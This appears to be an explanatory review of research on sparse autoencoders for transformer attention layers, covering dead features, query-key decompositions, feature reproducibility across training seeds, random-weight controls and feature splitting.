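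Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps running averages for each feature, which go out of date if the feature is inactive for a long time. When the feature fires again, the outdated averages can cause a disproportionately large update that makes it inactive again. Wang and colleagues switched to SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a feature's averages and weights only on steps where the feature receives a gradient.

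At large widths, using both changes together gave the lowest reconstruction error of the methods compared. The starting weights alone reconstructed better than AuxK at every width, even though they left more features dead at the largest width. For a given number of live features, AuxK had the highest error. It seems to revive many features that contribute little, so reducing the number of dead features can't be the only goal.

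### Are the extra features interpretable?

Features that fire can still be hard to understand. Wang and colleagues rated 50 randomly chosen features from a standard TopK SAE and 50 from one with the new starting weights, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. A score of 5 meant a clear pattern without exceptions, and 1 meant no discernible pattern. The new SAE had 31 features that scored 4 or 5 and an average score of 3.54, compared with 30 features and an average of 3.52 for the standard one.

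This tests the revived features only indirectly. The two SAEs start from different weights, so one can't match their features to find those that would otherwise have died. But if such features make up about half of the new dictionary, as in the table above, they would account for about 25 of its 50 sampled features. If all 25 were meaningless, the share of features with high scores would have dropped from 60% to about 30%, and it clearly did not. A smaller drop is harder to rule out because, with only 50 features per SAE, the true difference between the dictionaries could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction, and the difference between revived and other features could be about twice that.

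The ratings also don't show whether the language model uses the extra features. Testing that would require ablating them, as Kissane and colleagues did with the "board" feature. The small improvement in added loss suggests most of them have little effect on average text. They could still matter on the rare text where they fire, which is the main reason for wanting a million features.

Starting every feature in the high-variance directions might also worsen feature occlusion, in which an SAE misses the weaker parts of an activation. Wang and colleagues compared reconstruction errors within the weak directions and found almost no difference (0.00334 with their method and 0.00350 without). Very few live features in either SAE pointed mainly in those directions. Either the signal there is too weak for an SAE to learn from, or there are no separate features to find. Their method doesn't seem to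 worsen occlusion, but it doesn't fix it either.

### A large average activation

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many kinds of model, using the residual stream or its equivalent rather than attention outputs. Almost no SAE features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

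They found that some models have dimensions that are large and nearly constant on every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature whose encoder weight on the large dimension happens to start at 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, so it always fires. If the weight starts at −0.01, the feature gets −10 on every input and never fires. In general, if w is a feature's encoder row, x an activation and μ the average activation, then

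w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the input contains. The researchers measure the balance between them with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. From γ alone they derive how many features should be dead before training begins. With Φ the cumulative normal distribution and 100,000 test inputs, the share whose value never rises above zero is

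Φ(−4.26 / γ)

The constant 4.26 is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the largest of 100,000 normally distributed values exceeds their mean. At γ = 1 almost no features are dead in this way. At γ = 5 about 20% are, and for very large γ the share approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the average. A TopK SAE has more dead features, because a feature must also be among the k largest on at least one input. With 8,192 features and k = 64, the corresponding formula gives about 94% at γ = 5.

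The derivation assumes that activations are roughly normally distributed, and it overestimates the death rate in layers with many extreme values. Even so, γ closely tracked the initial death rate across 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genomic models, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for features that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that never make the top k.

Some dead features can recover during training. Those that died because they didn't rank in the top k recover fairly quickly, as the dominant features become less active. Those whose pre-activations are stuck below zero receive no gradient, and recover only once the SAE's bias has learned to subtract the average input. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to that average after two million steps. AuxK doesn't speed this up.

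The remedy is to start the bias at the average activation, which removes the constant term. Simon and colleagues recommend using the geometric median as the average, because a few extreme tokens can distort the mean. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the mean raised the share of features that were dead at the start from 55% to 89%, while centring on the geometric median reduced it to zero.

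Their evidence that the rescued features are useful is stronger than Wang and colleagues' ratings, though it comes from a protein model, ESM3. They checked which of 187 known biological concepts had at least one closely matching SAE feature. A standard SAE with 8,192 features matched 73 concepts, a centred one of the same size matched 127, and a centred one with only 2,048 features matched 100. For GPT-2, centring changed little after training because there were hardly any dead features to rescue.

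### Do the two explanations compete?

In principle, effective rank and the ratio γ capture separate problems. Wang and colleagues subtract the average before computing effective rank, so a large average can't affect it, and γ doesn't depend on how variance is spread across directions. Simon and colleagues found both problems in Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 96% of features were dead before training. Centring reduced this to 73%. The others stayed dead because four of the 4,096 principal directions held 99% of the variance, so on every input top-k selected the few features that happened to align with them. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed the remaining dead features.

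For attention outputs, it is less clear how much each explanation contributes. After centring, Simon and colleagues found substantial feature death only in layers whose effective rank was below about 2% of the full dimension. Attention outputs seem far above that, at about 60%, but the two percentages come from different formulas. Simon and colleagues use variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and they first rescale each token's activation. Squaring alone reduces the effective rank of the list 16, 2, 1 and 1 from 2.03 to 1.14. Simon and colleagues also counted these dead features before training, whereas Wang and colleagues counted theirs afterwards, so some of the features Wang and colleagues counted may have died because of stale optimizer averages or other effects of training.

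The average activation may also cause some of the dead features that Wang and colleagues attribute to low rank. Their SAEs start with both biases at zero, so nothing initially subtracts the average. If attention outputs have a large average that lies mostly outside their leading directions, projecting the features onto those directions would also remove most of the average's effect. This is speculation, since Simon and colleagues did not study γ for attention outputs. Training SAEs on centred attention outputs, with and without the new starting directions, would show how much low rank explains by itself. The ICML abstract calls low rank "a key factor" in dead features, which fits the evidence better than "a fundamental cause", the wording in the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper.

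### Why the death rates can't be compared

The near-zero rate for GPT-2 is much lower than the rates Kissane and colleagues found in the same model, but the two sets of SAEs differ in site, width and training method. Simon and colleagues used 8,192 features on the residual stream, and Kissane and colleagues used at least three times as many on z.

Studies also use different thresholds for counting a feature as dead. After training, Simon and colleagues test each feature on 100,000 held-out examples, while Wang and colleagues use 10 million tokens. A feature that fires at random on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of never firing in 100,000 tokens, but only about a 0.005% chance of never firing in 10 million. Simon and colleagues would therefore usually count this healthy but rare feature as dead, while Wang and colleagues almost never would.

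Simon and colleagues checked their threshold and found that the share of dead features levelled off at around 100,000 examples. This supports the threshold for dictionaries of 8,192 features, but wider dictionaries may have many more rare features, which a short test could wrongly count as dead.

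## 2024 to 2026: what output features leave unexplained

The features of an attention SAE show what information a layer moved, but not why its heads attended where they did. A feature that people can easily describe also may not be a unit the model uses. Both limitations would remain even if the SAE had no dead features.

Not knowing why a model attends to a particular token matters most when that choice is what we want to explain. Jermyn and colleagues point out that to answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to attend to one of the answers, and that all the interesting logic is in that choice. An output SAE might show that information about option B reached the last token, and direct feature attribution could trace it back to option B, but neither would show how the model chose B.

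The team also tried adding attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through features of the MLPs. The added features showed the layer and token at which attention had acted. They helped less than expected, because they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

### Why attention scores are hard to split

A head's attention score depends on two tokens, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. The lookup table for head 9.9 did this for a single route. Anthropic researchers began attributing attention scores to pairs of features later in 2025, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out the lookup table's algebra for the full score of any head.

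The split is exact apart from LayerNorm and the SAE's errors, but it is harder to use than the split of an output feature. A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 604 million feature pairs for each head, although only 400 contribute to a given score if each token has 20 active features. One also can't divide a pair's contribution between its two features, because removing either feature removes all of it.

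The softmax also makes attention more sensitive to some scores than to others. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 0 and −3, so the first gets 99.3% of the attention. Lowering the third score by 5 changes almost nothing, because that token had only 0.03% of the attention. Lowering the first score by 5 cuts the first token's share to 49%. A dictionary that reconstructs queries and keys accurately may therefore use much of its capacity on differences that barely affect the attention pattern.

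### Dictionaries for queries and keys

The most direct approach is to train SAEs on the queries and keys themselves. Farrell did this for single heads in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, during a two-week research sprint. In the induction head of a two-layer model without MLPs, a typical query feature fired on a token X, which was either one common token or any of a group of related ones. A typical key feature fired on a token that follows X. An induction head needs to match these two kinds of feature.

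One test used the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs". The model gave "urs" a probability of 0.89, and 0.88 when its attention pattern was computed from the SAE reconstructions. Removing the key feature for tokens that follow "D" lowered the probability to 0.008. Keeping only that key feature gave a probability of 0.78, although about 92 key features were active on an average token. In sequences of random tokens, subtracting the same feature damaged induction on "D" much more than on other tokens, as expected from the feature's description.

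The results for GPT-2 small were weaker. With reconstructed queries and keys, head 5.1 put only 0.13 of its attention on the right token, compared with 0.63 originally. For name mover head 9.9, the best-matching pair was a query feature for text in which a first name has appeared and a key feature for first names. This pair explains why the head attends to names, but it was the strongest for both "John" and "Mary", so it can't explain why the head prefers the correct name.

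Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to solve the problems of pairs and of irrelevant variation together. They worked on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

1. They trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features each on the residual stream entering the layer. One outputs the queries of all 12 heads and the other outputs the keys. The main training target was the attention pattern, so the dictionaries could ignore differences that the softmax removes.

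2. They computed how strongly each query feature interacts with each key feature in each head. This gives a table of 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, about 69 million.

3. They trained a mask that sets as many entries as possible to zero while keeping the attention patterns close to the originals.

The mask removed over 99.9% of the entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer. Substituting the reconstructed patterns into the model preserved nearly all of its performance. But this is a lenient test, because removing a layer's patterns altogether does limited harm.

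Some of the surviving pairs are easy to understand. In layer 10, a query feature for months pairs with a key feature for numbers, which could help complete a date. Several query features, including one that fires on titles that precede a name, pair with the same key feature for names. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest this may be why GPT-2 small has so many name mover heads, since each could specialise in a different reason for looking up a name.

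Many other pairs seemed extremely opaque, and between 80% and 95% of the features in both dictionaries died. The researchers had not used resampling, so poor training could explain some of this, but they also suspect that computing where a layer attends takes surprisingly few features. The method may also scale poorly, because it starts from the full table, and doubling both dictionaries quadruples the table's size.

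These dictionaries can explain why a head attends to a token, which an output SAE can't, but they don't show what the head copies from that token. Explaining both would require combining them with a decomposition of the head's values and outputs. The researchers expected that decomposition to be easier, since it involves neither products of features nor a softmax.

### Anthropic's attempts

Jermyn and colleagues first tried something more ambitious. They trained a new attention layer with many heads to imitate one layer of an existing model, and penalised complicated heads so that each would do one simple job. (They asked readers to treat all this work like preliminary results from a lab meeting.) The penalty for one head was

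(‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

Here W_QK is the head's query-key matrix, W_OV is its value-output matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

An example with β = ¾ shows why they chose this form. Suppose a layer follows four unrelated rules of the type "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C", and each rule needs one direction of size 1 in both matrices. Four separate heads have a total penalty of 4 × 1 = 4, while a single head that follows all four rules has a penalty of (4 × 4)^¾ = 8, so the penalty favours splitting them. Induction is different because it uses the same matching procedure whatever it copies. If matching takes four directions and copying takes another four, one head has a penalty of 8. Splitting the copying over four heads would repeat the matching in each and raise the total to 4 × 4^¾, about 11.3, so the penalty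 favours keeping induction in one head.

Training did not go as well as the theory. Some heads followed specific rules and others seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The team found it hard to scale the layer to many heads efficiently, and had no clear measure for comparing the many design choices. They think the approach can probably work, but not easily.

They then studied attention patterns alone, using a method called QK diagonalization. It also has separate encoders for queries and keys, but query feature i interacts only with key feature i, so a thousand features have a thousand interactions to interpret instead of a million. In the simplest version, each query feature and each key feature reads a single direction.

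This version could not reproduce the original patterns accurately with reasonably few active features. Around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more features did not help. The induction features often did more than match exact tokens. Some handled surnames, and others handled words for directions. The team suspects that features that read a single direction may be too limited, and has moved on to features that read several directions at once.

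Each feature in their multitoken transcoders, the dictionaries they had used to test for attention head superposition, shows both the token that information comes from and the token it goes to. An output SAE feature shows only the destination, so finding the source requires a separate attribution for each text. But the transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so, like output SAEs, they can't explain how those patterns arise. They are also less convenient to train because they need whole texts, while an output SAE can learn from one token position at a time.

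The team also found signs that attention features may extend beyond one layer. They trained one SAE jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. At the same error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs combined. A single-layer dictionary, like all the attention SAEs in the earlier sections, may therefore contain only part of some features.

### Thousands of simple heads

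Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), He and colleagues' replacement attention layer, achieved much of what Anthropic's had attempted. Each Lorsa head has an ordinary attention pattern but reads and writes only one direction, so its value vectors and its z are single numbers.

The layer keeps only the heads with the largest z at each token, multiplies each z by that head's fixed output direction, and sums the results. A head's z corresponds to a feature's activation in an SAE, and its output direction corresponds to the feature's decoder direction. However, z is produced by an attention pattern. Training minimises the difference between this layer's output and the original layer's output.

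In Pythia-160M, each layer of 12 heads became about 6,000 small heads, 64 of them active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer of 32 heads became about 32,000, with 128 active.

The main advantage over an output SAE is that each unit has only one attention pattern to explain, even if several original heads produced it together. For example, original heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute about equally to the small head in Pythia-160M that does induction for "you". Its queries depend mostly on features for the current token, such as "thank", and its keys depend mostly on features for a "you" that follows that same token. An output SAE could also have a feature for this case, but explaining its attention would require studying everything both original heads do.

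The researchers also found small heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt is "36+62=", three heads move the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other heads do the same for 62.

In automated ratings by a language model, the small heads scored about the same as attention-output SAEs of the same size. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, they scored significantly higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in the other 15.

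This only partly explains where the model attends. The small heads are not fully independent because they share query and key weights in groups (of 64 in Pythia-160M), and some groups contain heads with no obvious connection. Giving every head a simpler query-key comparison made the imitation significantly worse. The replacement layer also has eight times as many parameters as the original, and most of its heads are inactive. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of inactive heads, partly by initializing each group with the query and key weights of one original head.

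The replacement also leaves reconstruction errors. These correlate in size and direction with the errors of SAEs trained on the same layer, so the two methods probably miss some of the same structure.

### Query-key methods from 2026

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for small subspaces instead of single directions. A head's attention score is high when features in the query and the key line up within one of these subspaces. In large language models, they found such subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (which items in a text belong together). These results, along with the failure of Anthropic's single-direction features and the poor results of the simpler comparisons in Lorsa, suggest that explaining why a head attends to a token often takes more than one dimension.

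*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published in October, starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Because the query and key matrices are then both sums, their product splits into pairs of parts:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σₐ Σ_b (W_Qᵃ)ᵀ W_Kᵇ

One measure calculates the strength of each pair from the weights alone, and another calculates its strength on a particular text. Unlike an SAE's training, this method tests whether the model still behaves the same after many of the parts are switched off, including in combinations chosen to cause as much damage as possible. The method is therefore relevant to the other open question, whether the model really uses the units.

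### The same training with a different random seed

If an SAE finds the model's own units, training it again from different random weights should give roughly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same data in the same order, then paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

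Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore probably misses many meaningful features.

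Paulo and Belrose tested MLPs and the residual stream, not attention outputs. They found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Kissane and colleagues used, agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs. The GPT-2 small attention dictionaries may therefore be more reproducible than these percentages suggest.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured each feature's stability using 96 TopK SAEs trained on the layer 7 residual stream of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. They ran the same comparison for other SAE designs. These are the results for SAEs with similar sparsity and 16,384 features each.

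| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs less accurately. Longer training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

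Unstable features also matter less. Removing stable features made the reconstruction and the model's predictions much worse than removing four times as many unstable ones. (The researchers removed more unstable features because those fire less often.) Unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments.

Taken together, the unstable features of one SAE cover nearly the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differ, so they are not pure noise. In four dimensions, for example, one SAE might learn the four axes, and another might learn (½, ½, ½, ½) and three directions perpendicular to it with entries of ½ or −½. Both sets cover the whole space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the two SAEs would share no features under the 0.7 rule.

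If ablating a feature has the predicted effect, the model depends on that direction, but other directions in the same subspace might have passed a similar test. Gerasimov and colleagues note that such subspaces may partly reflect the low effective rank of attention outputs, so attention SAEs could be especially prone to the problem. Their GPT-2 results come from the residual stream, so they can't show whether this is true. To reduce the problem, they pooled the most stable features from several runs and trained briefly on the result. The SAEs they built this way were more reproducible and reconstructed about as well.

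### SAEs on models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They found that automated ratings could still make the features look meaningful, even though an untrained model has learned no concepts for an SAE to find. This fits the high scores Bricken and colleagues had seen for their control model with shuffled weights.

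Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that the underlying features are interesting, though they do not claim that SAEs learn no more from trained models than from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that checking whether features reappear with a different seed does distinguish trained models from random ones. On the residual stream of a GPT-2 with random weights, SAE features again earned high automated scores, but few of them reappeared.

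People rated GPT-2 small's attention features by a fairly strict standard, but they had no random-weight model for comparison. The roughly 80% of features they judged interpretable is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those features. The ablations of the "board" feature and the "and" features are much better evidence, because they measured effects on a trained model's predictions that no random model could have produced.

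### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

An SAE's width also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no width gives a complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

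Some of the features moved into the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction, which means it had been missing that information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for "make sure". Other moved features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already contained, but they improved it once the researchers removed the smaller SAE's overlapping features.

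A larger dictionary can also merge simple features into combinations. Suppose the direction for "blue" is (1, 0) and the direction for "square" is (0, 1). Representing a blue square with these two features takes an activation of 1 on each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE with room for nine features can lower its penalty by learning all nine combinations instead of the six basic properties.

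Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features to find out whether real features were combinations. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into parts related to science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time when given only the descriptions of its parts, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features must also contain something that the smaller SAE can't express.

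These experiments did not use GPT-2 small's attention outputs, but the attention SAEs showed similar splitting, with hundreds of induction features for one head. A count of attention features therefore depends partly on the width the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful, and recommend trying several widths to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model itself uses.

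### Usefulness in practice

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAEs detect harmful intent in users' prompts better than simpler tools do. On prompts unlike the training examples, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards, though it did not abandon SAEs. These experiments used the residual stream, so they don't show how attention features would perform.

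This task favours probes, which need labelled examples, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Kissane and colleagues had no labels for "a repeated name that earlier came before 'and'" until they got the idea from their SAE, and they could then test it by editing prompts, without relying on the SAE. A feature used this way doesn't have to be unique or indivisible, as long as it leads to a prediction that researchers can check by another method.
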